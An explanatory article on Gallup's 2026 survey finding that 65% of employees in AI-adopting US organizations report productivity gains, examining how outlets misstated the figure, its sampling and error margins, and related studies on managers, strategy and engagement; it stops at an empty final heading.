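# The 2026 Gallup finding that 65% of workers say AI improves their productivity

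## What the poll found and the terms needed to read it

Gallup surveys US employees every quarter and since 2023 has tracked how many of them use artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs. In spring 2026, it reported that 65% of employees whose organizations have implemented AI said it has had a "somewhat" or "extremely" positive effect on their own productivity. Another 7% said the effect was somewhat or extremely negative, and a little over a quarter reported neither. Only 12% strongly agreed that AI has transformed how work gets done in their organization.

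These percentages describe employees of what Gallup calls AI-adopting organizations. Gallup counts an employer as AI-adopting when the employee surveyed says it has implemented AI tools to improve its practices, as 41% of US employees did in February 2026. The 65% figure covers all employees in these organizations "regardless of how often they personally use AI", according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Gallup's article on the February survey.

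The gap between 65% and 12% exaggerates the difference between personal gain and organizational change, because Gallup counted the answers differently. The 65% combines mild and strong positive answers, while the 12% includes only people who chose the strongest answer available. On productivity, 16% chose the strongest answer ("extremely positive"), so the gap between strong answers is about four points. This comparison is still rough, since people rated an effect in one case and agreed or disagreed with a statement in the other, but it is fairer than comparing 65% with 12%.

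### How the figure travelled

Gallup published the 65% figure on 8 April in *State of the Global Workplace 2026* (2026), an annual report mostly about how engaged employees are in their work, with data from more than 140 countries and territories. The figure appears in a section on AI. According to an editor's note, that section draws on US surveys and not on the Gallup World Poll, the worldwide survey behind most of the report. The accompanying press release, *Global Employee Engagement Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (2026), led with engagement and did not mention the 65%.

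Kemp's article gave a fuller account later that month, reporting the same 65% and identifying the survey, which Gallup ran from 4 to 19 February 2026 among 23,717 US employees. In the Associated Press's 14 April story, *‘I don’t need help’*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) correctly limited the finding to workers who say their organization has adopted AI. They wrote that about four in ten workers are in this group, and that about two-thirds "of those workers" see a benefit to their productivity and efficiency.

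On 20 May the technology site Tech.co omitted the qualification from its headline, "Study: 65% of US Workers Say AI Has Improved Their Productivity".

Gallup repeated the question that same month. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, which tracks the company's AI questions from one wave (one round of the survey) to the next, lists the May result as 65% again. Seventeen percent answered "extremely positive," and 14% strongly agreed that AI has transformed work in their organization. Gallup later used the May figure in an explainer for managers, *AI and Workplace Productivity*, which specifies that the figure covers only workers in organizations that have adopted AI.

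| | February 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all US employees who** | | | |
| use AI at work at least a few times a year | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| use AI at work a few times a week or more | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| say their organization has adopted AI | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| **Share of employees in AI-adopting organizations who** | | | |
| report a positive effect on their productivity | 65% | 65% | – |
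| report an "extremely positive" effect | 16% | 17% | – |
| strongly agree AI has transformed how work gets done | 12% | 14% | – |

The last column has blanks because Gallup's tracker has August readings for use and adoption, but its latest readings for productivity and transformation are from May. A story from August or later that presents the 65% as new is therefore repeating a result from the May or February wave. The summer's news coverage of Gallup's workplace polling mostly dealt with other numbers. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), from 21 July, reported the May figures for use and adoption but not productivity. The Star's *US survey shows workers lukewarm about AI without clear rules* (2026), a 12 August story from the German news agency dpa, covered Gallup's finding that 31% of US employees are engaged at work.

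In both February and May, 65% of employees in AI-adopting organizations said AI had improved their productivity, but the share of employees who worked in such organizations rose from 41% to 47%. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all US employees who worked in one and reported a gain, which was about 27% in February and about 31% in May.

### What the retellings lost

The base of a percentage is the group of people it describes a share of. The base of the 65% is employees in organizations that have adopted AI. Tech.co's headline applied the figure to all US workers, a group more than twice as large. For the headline to be true, the 59% of employees who did not say in February that their organization had adopted AI would have to report gains at the same rate as those who did, and nothing Gallup published supports that. Some of the 59% surely do benefit, since people can use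 a chatbot at work without any decision by their employer, so the 27% is a minimum for the whole workforce, not an estimate. But half of all employees used AI less than a few times a year or never, so 65% is not a plausible figure for the whole workforce.

Other outlets made smaller versions of the same mistake. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* gives the 65% without specifying a group, although the article correctly refers to employees at companies using AI. UNLEASH's *Gallup's State of the Global Workplace 2026 Report* (2026), written for human resources managers, made the same mistake as Tech.co, but with the other number, reporting that "just 12% of workers" believe AI has meaningfully changed how work gets done.

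*AI at Work, Quantified*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a subtler substitution. It opens with the finding that most US workers "who used AI" saw their productivity rise, and only later gives the correct base, employees of organizations that have adopted AI. The two groups overlap, but Gallup's base includes people who never open the AI tool their company bought and excludes people who draft emails with a private chatbot account at a company that has adopted no AI.

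Tech.co also got the source of the number wrong. The article describes the poll as one of the largest in the world, with 141,444 employed respondents. That is the number of employed people in the worldwide data, which Gallup collected between January and December 2025. Gallup put the AI question to US employees in February 2026, after the worldwide collection had ended. In its summary of the global report, *Global Employee Engagement Continues Decline*, Gallup calls the early 2026 US workforce survey "separate". The mistake is understandable, because the report's web page gives the worldwide total near the top and the note about US surveys much further down. The error makes a US sample look international and six times as large as it was.

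### Two ways for businesses to lag

News accounts of the poll usually add that businesses lag behind their workers. This can mean that fewer organizations than individuals have adopted AI, or that the organizations that have adopted it see little change in their results. Both claims appear in Gallup's material, but they are based on different numbers.

Kemp writes in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that adoption by organizations had been "previously lagging the growth rate of individual AI use". In February, 50% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, while 41% said their organization had adopted it. That nine-point gap narrowed to five points in May and four in August. On this measure, organizations have nearly caught up. They may have caught up completely, since one in five employees does not know whether their organization has adopted AI, and some of those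 organizations must have.

Whether individual use of AI leads or trails organizational integration also depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In Gallup's tracker, 49% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, but only 32% use it a few times a week or more, a 17-point gap that Gallup calls an "integration-adoption lag." When occasional users are included, individual use is four points higher than integration.

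Gallup changes the base again in the same passage when it describes the 49% of employees as "49% of U.S. organizations". A company with 10,000 employees counts once in a tally of organizations but, in effect, 10,000 times in a survey of workers. Kemp notes that organizations of that size are among the most likely to adopt AI, so the share of employees whose organization has adopted AI should be well above the share of organizations that have adopted it.

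The other claim is that there is a lag in results. Jon Clifton, Gallup's chief executive, said in the April press release that businesses are investing heavily, but "the results are not showing up in the bottom line". Tech.co made the same claim when it called the poll another example of businesses "failing to cash in" on AI tools, and cited the 12% as evidence. But the 12% measures whether employees think AI has transformed the way work gets done, not whether companies profit from it. A company can earn more by using AI to do the same things a little faster, or reorganize around AI and lose money. Better evidence comes from a non-Gallup survey of executives, cited by both Gallup and Tech.co, in which 89% reported no effect on their company's labor productivity over three years.

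### Faster tasks, productive workers, productive firms

Labor productivity, the quantity those executives were estimating, is output per hour worked, or in some business surveys sales per employee. Gallup's 65% is based on self-reports, meaning each respondent's own estimate of AI's effect rather than a measurement of time, output or pay. To answer, employees have to compare how their work went with how it would have gone without AI, which nobody has observed. They may well be the best judges available, since few employers keep records of how long a letter or a summary used to take. But their answers don't show how large the effect is, because a person who saves ten minutes a week and a person who saves a full day can both truthfully choose "somewhat positive".

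The answer also doesn't settle what became more productive. An analyst might need eight hours to draft a report without AI and four with it, and the draft might then wait a week for a department head to approve it. Drafting takes half the time, but whether the analyst is more productive depends on how they use the other four hours. If they produce a second report of the same quality, their output per hour has doubled. If they spend those hours correcting the AI's mistakes, there is no gain, and drafting only seemed faster because the correction time wasn't counted.

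Suppose the analyst does write the second report. The department head still approves only one a week, so the second report joins a queue. The firm delivers the same number of reports for the same number of paid hours, so its labor productivity is unchanged. The analyst can correctly tell Gallup that AI has had an extremely positive effect, while the department head can correctly tell another pollster that it has had none. The firm gains only if it speeds up approvals or uses the analyst's spare hours for something that doesn't depend on them.

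Some of Gallup's later data fit this picture. In November, Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users, who use AI a few times a week or more, say they now spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in collaboration. People largely search and write alone, but waiting for approval involves someone else.

Kemp's explanation, in the article on the February survey, is that many organizations have not yet redesigned their workflows and roles around AI. That may be right, but the poll does not test it. Workers would give the same pattern of answers if the gains were real but too small to show in a company's accounts, or if they overestimated the gains. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires knowing how much time people save, what they do with it, and whether measurements support their estimates.

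## How Gallup's survey arrived at 65 percent

### Who answered

Gallup takes its respondents from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 US adults who have agreed to take surveys. People cannot sign up for the panel themselves. Since 2004, Gallup has recruited members by contacting randomly chosen telephone numbers and home addresses, which gives every US household a known chance of being invited. Opt-in panels recruit through advertisements or lists such as an airline's loyalty program members, and most let people join uninvited. As Gallup explains in a comparison of the two methods, nobody knows how likely a given person was to end up in an opt-in panel, and statisticians need that probability to generalize from a sample to a population.

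Random recruitment also protects against a newer problem, AI-generated respondents, because people can join the Gallup Panel only if Gallup contacts them first. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a study of the same surveys by a researcher affiliated with Gallup, cites 2025 research in which such respondents passed the usual quality checks of online surveys at very high rates.

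The 23,717 panel members in the February wave answered the questionnaire online. All were 18 or older and worked full or part time for an organization in the United States, which seems to leave out the self-employed. Gallup then weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the country. If graduates made up 50% of respondents but 40% of adults, for example, each graduate's answer would count as four-fifths of an answer. Gallup weights by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using population figures from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households.

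Gallup's weighting targets do not include occupation or industry, although AI use varies widely between industries. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 76% of employees in technology used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 33% in retail. If technology workers answer surveys more readily than retail workers, weighting by education corrects only part of the imbalance. Gallup can also email web surveys to only about 80,000 of its 100,000 panel members. The remaining fifth probably use AI less than other people do, so the survey may overstate use a little.

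### What Gallup asked

Before asking about AI, Gallup gives respondents a definition covering any computer that "does or enhances a task that is normally performed by a person". Read literally, the definition includes a spell checker or a spreadsheet adding up a column, but most respondents seem to have newer tools in mind. When Gallup asked AI users in 2025 which kinds they used at work, more than six in ten named chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% named writing and editing tools, and 14% named coding assistants.

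The next question is "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", with seven possible answers from "daily" to "never". Gallup counts everyone who answers "a few times a year" or more often as a user, so a person who used AI once last year is a non-user. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 46% of employees were users and 49% chose "never", which leaves only about 5% who used AI once a year or less.

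The 65% is a share of the employees who said their organization has implemented AI tools. Kemp sometimes adds that the tools are meant to improve "productivity, efficiency and quality". If the survey question includes those words, employees who think their company's chatbot has improved nothing may hesitate to say yes, and the base would then include slightly more people who are satisfied with the tools.

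The wording of the productivity question matters most and is the hardest to establish, because Kemp's articles paraphrase it. Makridis quotes a version about the future, in which respondents rate the impact they think "these artificial intelligence (AI) tools will have on your individual productivity and efficiency" on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Gallup also reported the results as expectations in 2024, describing workers who thought AI "will have" an extremely positive impact.

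In 2026, O'Brien and Sanders wrote that AI "has had" a positive impact on workers' individual productivity and efficiency. Only the verb differs from the older question's wording, so Gallup probably kept the question but asked about the past. If Gallup did not change the tense, the 65% would measure workers' hopes. That is unlikely, because Gallup described the results of both the February and May waves as effects people had already felt, but only the questionnaire could confirm this.

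### Employees who don't know

Until mid-2025, employees could answer the question about their organization only with yes or no, so those who didn't know had to guess. The share answering yes rose from 33% in May 2024 to 44% in May 2025. In August 2025, Gallup added a "don't know" option, and 23% of employees chose it. The yes share fell from 44% to 37%, and the no share fell from 56% to 40%.

The share of employees using AI at work rose from 40% to 45% over the same three months, so employers had not started abandoning it. If the new option was the only thing that changed, about 7 of the 23 points came from people who would otherwise have guessed yes and about 16 from people who would have guessed no. Kemp therefore warns against comparing results from before and after the change. The 33% from 2024 and the 49% from 2026, for example, are different measures.

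One in five employees still did not know in May 2026 whether their organization had adopted AI. In Kemp's breakdown from August 2025, 26% of individual contributors (employees responsible only for their own work) chose "don't know", compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Part-time, on-site and frontline workers were also more often unsure. The employees Gallup counts as working for AI-adopting organizations are therefore only those who know that their organization has adopted AI, and managers and office workers make up a larger share of this group than of those organizations' entire staff. Since managers also report gains more often, this probably raises the 65%.

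The effect could be large. If half of the fifth of employees who were unsure in February worked for an employer that had adopted AI, adding them would enlarge the base from 41% to 51% of all employees. If none of them had become more productive, the share reporting a gain would fall from 65% to 52%. This is a pessimistic case, since some of them presumably benefit from their own chatbot accounts or from company software they don't recognize as AI.

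### Trends to August 2026

Gallup first asked about AI use in 2023, when 21% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year. It asked again in the second quarter of 2024 and has asked every quarter since the second quarter of 2025.

| Wave | Use AI at least a few times a year | Use AI a few times a week or more | Use AI daily | Say their organization has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
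| May 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 44% (no "don't know" option) |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share of employees using AI at all rose by eight points, and the share using it a few times a week or more rose by nine. The share using it only occasionally therefore hardly changed. New people kept trying AI, and about as many occasional users became frequent ones.

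Makridis could observe this directly because many panel members answer in several waves. From one wave to the next, 28% of occasional users became frequent users, while 17.5% dropped to once a year or less. Frequent use was more stable. In the next wave they answered, 77% of frequent users remained so and 7% had almost stopped. Some people evidently try AI at work and then give it up, but far more start using it.

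The figure for organizational adoption moved more slowly until this spring. In *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, Kemp reported no meaningful change at the end of 2025, when it went from 37% to 38%. It then rose by three points in February and six in May. The figure could rise without any new adoption if workers learned about tools their company already had. Kemp rejects this explanation for the May increase because the "don't know" share stayed at one in five. If awareness had driven the rise, that share should have shrunk as unsure employees switched to yes.

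The argument is good but incomplete, because it rules out only a simple move from "don't know" to yes. An employee could also confidently but wrongly answer no, then correct the answer three months later, which would raise the yes share without changing the "don't know" share. Real growth is still the likelier explanation for most of the six points, because employees' own use of AI was rising over the same months.

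### From 65% to a share of all employees

Multiplying the 65% by the share of employees in AI-adopting organizations gives about 27% of all US employees in February and 31% in May. The same calculation for the strongest answer, "extremely positive", gives about 7% of all employees in February and 8% in May.

These shares are minimums because they leave out AI users in other organizations. In February, 50% of all employees used AI at work, but only 41% reported that their employer had adopted it. So at least 9% of employees used AI without reporting that their employer had adopted it. The true share must be higher, since many people in AI-adopting organizations don't use AI.

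Adding their gains would probably not raise the total much. O'Brien and Sanders report that, among AI users, just over half of individual contributors and about seven in ten leaders said AI had made them more productive. If those rates cover users in all organizations, as the wording suggests, then between 26% and 35% of all employees in February were AI users who reported a gain. The share should be towards the lower end of that range because individual contributors far outnumber leaders, so three in ten is a reasonable guess.

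### How precise the 65% is

A survey of some employees will differ by chance from a survey of all of them. O'Brien and Sanders report a margin of sampling error of ±0.9 percentage points for the full February sample. The 65% figure comes from a smaller group, so its margin of error is wider. Gallup has not published that margin, but readers can approximate it.

For a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. With 23,717 people and p at 50%, where the margin is widest, that is 0.64 points. Gallup's margin of 0.9 points is about 1.4 times as large. Most of the difference presumably comes from weighting, because counting some answers more than others makes the estimate less precise. Squaring 1.4 gives a "design effect" of about 2, meaning that Gallup's 23,717 respondents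 give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 12,000.

If 41% of respondents were in AI-adopting organizations, the base contained about 9,700 people. For a share of 65%, the formula gives a margin of 0.95 points, which rises to about 1.3 points when multiplied by 1.4.

This assumes that everyone in the wave answered the AI questions. Makridis writes that only about 10,000 people do so each quarter, which would make the base about 4,100 people and the margin about 2.1 points, but that figure fits only the early waves. Makridis's summary of the data lists 9,322 people for 2023, 9,966 for 2024, 52,729 for the three waves of 2025, and 22,563 for February 2026. The February 2026 count is close to Gallup's 23,717, and is lower because Makridis left out workers younger than 20 or older than 65.

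Some people on that list may not have answered every AI question. The study has about 79,000 answers on how often people use AI. Subtracting everyone surveyed in 2023 and 2024 leaves almost 60,000 for the four waves from 2025 on, or about 15,000 per wave. With 15,000 respondents, the margin of error on the 65% would be about 1.7 points. On any of these assumptions, asking all employees in AI-adopting organizations the same questions would very probably have given a result between 63% and 67%.

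The May result can't reliably show whether the newly included employees reported gains as often as the earlier ones, even though the figure stayed at 65% as the base grew. The new employees made up only about an eighth of the base. If they had reported gains ten points less often than everyone else, the overall figure would have dropped by 1.3 points, which is too little for a survey of this size to detect reliably.

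### Errors that a larger sample would not fix

A margin of error of one or two points covers only chance variation in who was sampled. Gallup cautions that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce further error or bias, and these matter far more for the 65% figure.

Respondents never state how much they gained. In February, 49% of the base answered "somewhat positive" and 16% "extremely positive". If the first group produced 1% more per hour because of AI and the second group 5% more, the average gain across the base would be about 1.3%, ignoring the few who reported a loss. If the gains were 10% and 40%, the average would be about 11%. Gallup would have reported 65% in both cases, although economists would regard the first average as modest and the second as extraordinary.

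Gallup also has no comparison with similar work done without AI. Makridis came closer by analyzing the panel's repeated answers to the question about expected productivity. Across 2,856 responses, frequent users rated AI's effect about 1.1 standard deviations higher than people who used it once a year or less, a very large difference for a survey answer. Some people answered in more than one wave, so Makridis could also compare the same person's answers when they used AI frequently and when they did not. In that comparison, the difference for workers with average trust in their leaders shrank to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

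Makridis sees this as a sign of a selection effect, in which people who expect more from AI are more likely to become frequent users. The evidence is limited because only 344 responses allowed the second comparison, which could have missed a sizeable real effect. Still, it is a reason not to treat frequent users' high ratings as proof that using AI more makes a given person more productive.

The 65% includes people who rarely or never use AI. Gallup reports that 36% of employees in AI-adopting organizations strongly agree that their manager supports AI use, and that 78% of these employees use AI at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of the others. Together, these figures imply that about 56% of employees in these organizations are frequent users. Even if all of them had reported a gain in May, at least nine of the 65 percentage points would have come from people who use AI less often.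 Many of those people may be right, since an analyst who uses AI twice a month for a tedious report can save real time. But an employee who never uses AI can at most be describing an indirect benefit from colleagues' use.

Employees who do not use AI are more likely to lower the 65% figure than raise it. When Gallup asked about using AI to deal with customers, 68% of employees who had done so said it had a positive effect, compared with 13% of those who had not. In February, about a quarter of employees who had AI tools available at work but did not use them said they had tried AI on the job and had not found it helpful.

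## Which workers report gains, and what Gallup says about managers

### What people use AI for

Workers who use AI for coding report productivity gains more often than those who use it for writing or searching, the most common uses. According to Kemp, about half of AI users in the May 2026 wave wrote with it and about half searched with it, and roughly two-thirds of each group said AI had improved their productivity. Only about one in six used it for coding, but 77% of them reported a gain.

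| Use | Share of AI users with this use | Share of those people who report a positive effect on their productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistance | 16% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 77% |
| Presentations and slides | 17% | 76% |
| Data science or analytics | 18% | 75% |
| Writing and editing | 51% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 65% |

Part of the 12-point spread probably arises because people who use AI for code tend to use it often. In May, frequent users made up about 58% of all AI users. Since 22% of frequent users and 8% of infrequent users had AI help with code, about four in five of the coders behind the 77% figure are frequent users. The productivity question also covers AI as a whole, so a programmer who uses AI for code, slides and searching gives one answer that counts in all three rows. A use can therefore look helpful because the people who choose it get a lot out of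 AI in general.

According to Kemp's November article, frequent users told Gallup that searching and writing now take them less time, but most notice no change in mental effort. Checking an AI draft may be as tiring as writing one, or the hard part of a report may always have been deciding what it should conclude. These answers have the same weakness as the 65% figure because they depend on workers' memories of how work used to be.

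### One purpose or seven

The pattern is steeper when Gallup groups people by how many purposes they use AI for. Among those who use it for one or two purposes, 45% report a positive effect on their productivity. The share is 66% for three or four purposes, 78% for five or six, and 90% for seven or more.

Kemp warns that this relationship alone does not prove that adding uses would help. Employees who already find AI valuable may look for more things to do with it, and some jobs offer more opportunities to use it than others.

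Differences between jobs alone could produce this pattern. Suppose 90% of people in jobs that suit AI report a gain, compared with 40% in other jobs, regardless of how many purposes they use it for. Suppose also that people in well-suited jobs make up 10% of those with one or two purposes, 52% of those with three or four, 76% of those with five or six, and everyone with seven or more. The shares reporting a gain would then be exactly 45%, 66%, 78% and 90%. Yet in this hypothetical workforce, a manager who persuaded someone with one use to try six more would not make that person any more likely to report a gain.

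In a national survey reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), fewer than half of workers used generative AI within most occupations and tasks. People who do very similar work evidently differ a lot in whether they use it, so curiosity or skill may matter as much as the job.

AI use also differs between employers. In the 2024 and 2025 data that Makridis analyzed, 42% of AI users whose organization had a clear AI strategy used AI to automate basic tasks, compared with 33% of other AI users. The shares who used it to identify problems were 25% and 15%. Workers who use AI in many ways may therefore be more likely to have a well-organized employer, which could raise their productivity in other ways.

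Even if adding uses does help, the percentages measure how many people report a gain, not how large it is. Someone who uses AI in seven ways has seven chances to find one that works, and can truthfully report a positive effect even if the other six save no time. An employer could test Kemp's advice to apply AI across more tasks by training randomly chosen employees in additional uses, then comparing their output with everyone else's.

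### Leaders and people with good jobs

Leaders rate AI's effect on their productivity most highly. Gallup reports that 21% of them call it extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. Leaders also use AI much more often. Between 2023 and May 2026, the share using it frequently rose from 17% to 51% among leaders, from 15% to 36% among managers, and from 9% to 26% among individual contributors.

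Access to AI tools explains some of this difference. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that, in the February survey, 67% of leaders and 46% of individual contributors were frequent users in organizations that make AI tools available. Leaders in these organizations were about one and a half times as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently, compared with about twice as likely in the workforce as a whole. Kemp attributes much of the remaining gap to leaders spending more of their time writing, planning and analyzing at a desk.

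Leaders may not benefit more from AI than other people who use it as often. If the 21% and 13% also describe organizations that have adopted AI, there are about 31 "extremely positive" ratings for every 100 frequent users among leaders and 28 among individual contributors. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different survey waves and some strong ratings may come from infrequent users, but it suggests that the gap in ratings mostly reflects the gap in use.

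AI use has also spread unevenly by income. In 2023, frequent users made up about 8% to 11% of most household income groups. By February 2026, according to Makridis, the share was nearly 46% in households earning $180,000 or more and about 19% in those earning less than $48,000.

Gallup's October findings, from a different survey, point the same way. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees who use AI describe gains in speed and creativity, but are more likely than others to hold good jobs already. The data come from the American Job Quality Study (Revell, 2026, *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits*), a two-year project Gallup ran with Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund. Only about four in ten US workers say they have a decent job, according to *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (Peck, 2026).

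AI use is lower in the October study than in Gallup's quarterly tracker. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly and 54% have not used it at work. In the tracker's August wave, 32% used it at least a few times a week, a stricter standard. The October study's figures are close to the tracker's from the previous winter, so Gallup may have collected the answers earlier, though differences between the questions could also explain the gap.

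*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 38,375 adults for Northeastern University, found a similar divide. Reported time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. If people with better jobs take up AI first, some of the advantages users have over non-users, including interesting work and the freedom to choose how to do it, will come from their jobs rather than from AI.

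Still, according to Gallup, frequent AI users are twice as likely as other workers to fear that technology will displace them, so they are not simply giving cheerful answers to every question about work.

### Why organizations change less, according to Gallup

Gallup's explanation is that individuals can speed up their own tasks, but an organization changes only when AI fits its systems and its managers support the technology. The evidence comes from employees whose organizations make AI available. Kemp compares those who strongly agree with a statement about their workplace to the other employees.

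| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Frequent users among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AI integrates well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports AI use | 78% | 44% |
| My organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

The contrast is sharper for organizational change. Meinen and Mulherin report in *AI's Effect on Workplace Culture* that 33% of employees who strongly agree that their manager champions AI also strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done in their organization, compared with 4% of other employees.

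In the earlier example, an analyst used AI to write two reports a week, but the department head approved only one. A manager could fix that by delegating approvals or dropping a step, while the analyst couldn't, however skilled with AI. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, told the finance news site CFO Dive that local managers are "the best lever we've found so far" because they work closely with employees and know what the jobs involve.

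Only 36% of employees in AI-adopting organizations strongly agree that they have such support, and Gallup offers an explanation. Managers had an average of 12.1 people reporting to them in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, so each has less time to help. In a Gallup roundtable of 102 chief human resources officers, half were not confident that their managers could guide employees' AI use, and 57% said they were giving managers AI training.

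Gallup cites a 2002 study of US firms in which information technology did little for productivity unless companies also reorganized work and trained employees. This is probably the paper by the economists Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, which Makridis also cites. It supports the idea that a new tool raises productivity only alongside other changes. But the firms that gained had decentralized decisions and widened workers' responsibilities, a much bigger change than having a manager who encourages people to try a chatbot.

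Gallup's figures also limit how much managers can explain. Even among employees with supportive managers, only 33% strongly agree that AI has transformed work. If every manager became supportive, and if manager support caused the whole difference between 33% and 4%, the overall share would rise from the 12% measured in February, but only to 33%.

In organizations with AI, 24% of employees said their workplace culture had improved over the past year, 25% said it had worsened and 51% saw no change. Where employers had not adopted AI, 59% saw no change and the rest were evenly split between improved and worsened, so adoption seems to come with more change in both directions. Among employees with AI-supportive managers, 31% reported an improvement, compared with 21% of other employees. This gap is much narrower than the one for transformation.

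### Employees who have AI and rarely use it

Some people with access to AI use it infrequently or never, and Kemp reports their reasons.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Worry about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

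The non-users' figures add up to 171%, so many people gave more than one reason. Kemp considers ethics and usefulness the most significant barriers to starting, because non-users and infrequent users differ most on those reasons. Concern about data is almost as common among people who have started using AI as among those who have not, so it does not seem to prevent use altogether.

Managers can address some of these objections. Clear rules about which documents employees may paste into a chatbot would answer much of the worry about data, and a demonstration might persuade some who doubt AI's usefulness. Better instructions won't resolve the objections of people who think using AI is wrong. Some of the 39% who doubt that AI can help are probably right about their own jobs. Kemp notes that current generative AI has less to offer in some occupations than in others.

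### Following the same workers over time

These comparisons are all between groups of employees that may have differed before AI arrived. Makridis's study of the Gallup panel can also compare the same employees over time, because more than 60% of its respondents answered in at least two waves.

The study examines explanations similar to Gallup's. Makridis uses a yes-or-no question about whether the organization has communicated a clear plan for integrating AI, and another about whether employees trust its leadership. Neither question is about an employee's own manager. Makridis links them to managers by arguing that employees infer a strategy from everyday communication, and cites as evidence that employees who recently received meaningful feedback report a clear strategy more often. The connection is weak. After accounting for other workplace ratings, employees who rate their feedback one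 standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers typically spread) are only four percentage points more likely to report a strategy.

A clear strategy is a much better predictor of use. Employees who report one are about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than otherwise similar employees who do not. Makridis also analyzes strategy together with six workplace ratings. In that analysis, feedback, respect and concern for wellbeing no longer predict frequent use. Trust in leadership still does, but adds less than two percentage points per standard deviation.

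The main test concerns engagement, which Makridis measures with four survey items:

- employees know what is expected of them
- they have the opportunity to do what they do best
- someone encourages their development
- their opinions seem to count

In comparisons between people, frequent AI users in organizations without a clear strategy were about as engaged as people who rarely or never used AI. In organizations with a clear strategy, frequent users' advantage in engagement was 0.213 standard deviations larger, which would move a person from the middle of the workforce past about 8% of other workers.

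Makridis then adds person fixed effects, a method that compares each worker with himself or herself over time. If one analyst has always enjoyed the job and uses AI daily under a clear strategy, while another has always disliked the job and never uses AI, a comparison between them would attribute the whole difference in their engagement to AI. Person fixed effects would instead compare each analyst's answers in 2024 and 2026, find no change, and attribute nothing to AI. The estimates therefore rely only on people whose AI use, or whose employer's strategy, changed between survey waves.

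When Makridis controls for lasting differences between people and changes that affected everyone from one wave to the next, the extra engagement falls by about 70%, from 0.213 to 0.064 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller estimate runs from about 0.01 to 0.12. An increase of 0.064 standard deviations would move someone from the middle past fewer than 3% of other workers.

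Some of the drop may come from employees answering the strategy question carelessly. Their mistakes would look like changes between waves and shrink an estimate that relies entirely on changes. The true figure could therefore be somewhat above 0.064. It could also be lower, because the method cannot remove the effects of things that change at the same time as AI use, such as a promotion or a better boss.

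The results for burnout and job satisfaction are weaker still. In comparisons between workers, frequent users without a clear strategy reported more burnout, and having a strategy offset much of the difference. When Makridis compares the same workers over time, the offset is too small to distinguish from zero, and the same is true of satisfaction. Makridis acknowledges that sorting probably explains part of the original pattern.

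Another test follows people who changed employers. Among them, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with 0.272 standard deviations more burnout, and a clear strategy offset 0.234 of that. Makridis features this result prominently, but the interval around the offset runs from below zero to about 0.53, so the data are also compatible with no offset.

In October, *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (Harter, 2026) linked falling clarity about expectations at work to the need for managers to support employees as AI arrives. Makridis's data do not suggest that AI use caused the fall. Frequent use made no detectable difference to workers' ratings of whether they knew what was expected of them, with or without a clear strategy. The clearest result was for having the right materials and equipment. Frequent users without a strategy rated this lower than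 they did when they rarely used AI, and a clear strategy more than offset the drop. This result fits Gallup's emphasis on systems better than its emphasis on managers.

### Trust and expected productivity

The most striking evidence for Gallup's explanation concerns trust in leadership. When Makridis compares the same workers over time, the productivity advantage they see in frequent AI use grows by 0.61 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of trust. The figure is 0.72 when Makridis accounts for trends in each occupation. These effects are much larger than those on engagement and, unlike them, grow when Makridis removes lasting differences between people.

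These figures are also much less reliable. The first is based on 344 responses and the second on 266, and the answers describe what respondents expect from AI, not its effects so far. The interval around the 0.61 runs from about 0.1 to 1.1.

The 0.61 is also the difference between two trends. For each standard deviation increase in trust in their leaders, frequent users' expectations of AI rose by about 0.23, while those of people who rarely or never used AI fell by about 0.38. More than half of the difference therefore comes from the decline among people who hardly use AI, which is hard to explain and may be a quirk of a small sample. By the same calculation, additional trust made frequent users only about five percentage points more likely to choose the top rating, "extremely positive".

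### Objections to the manager explanation

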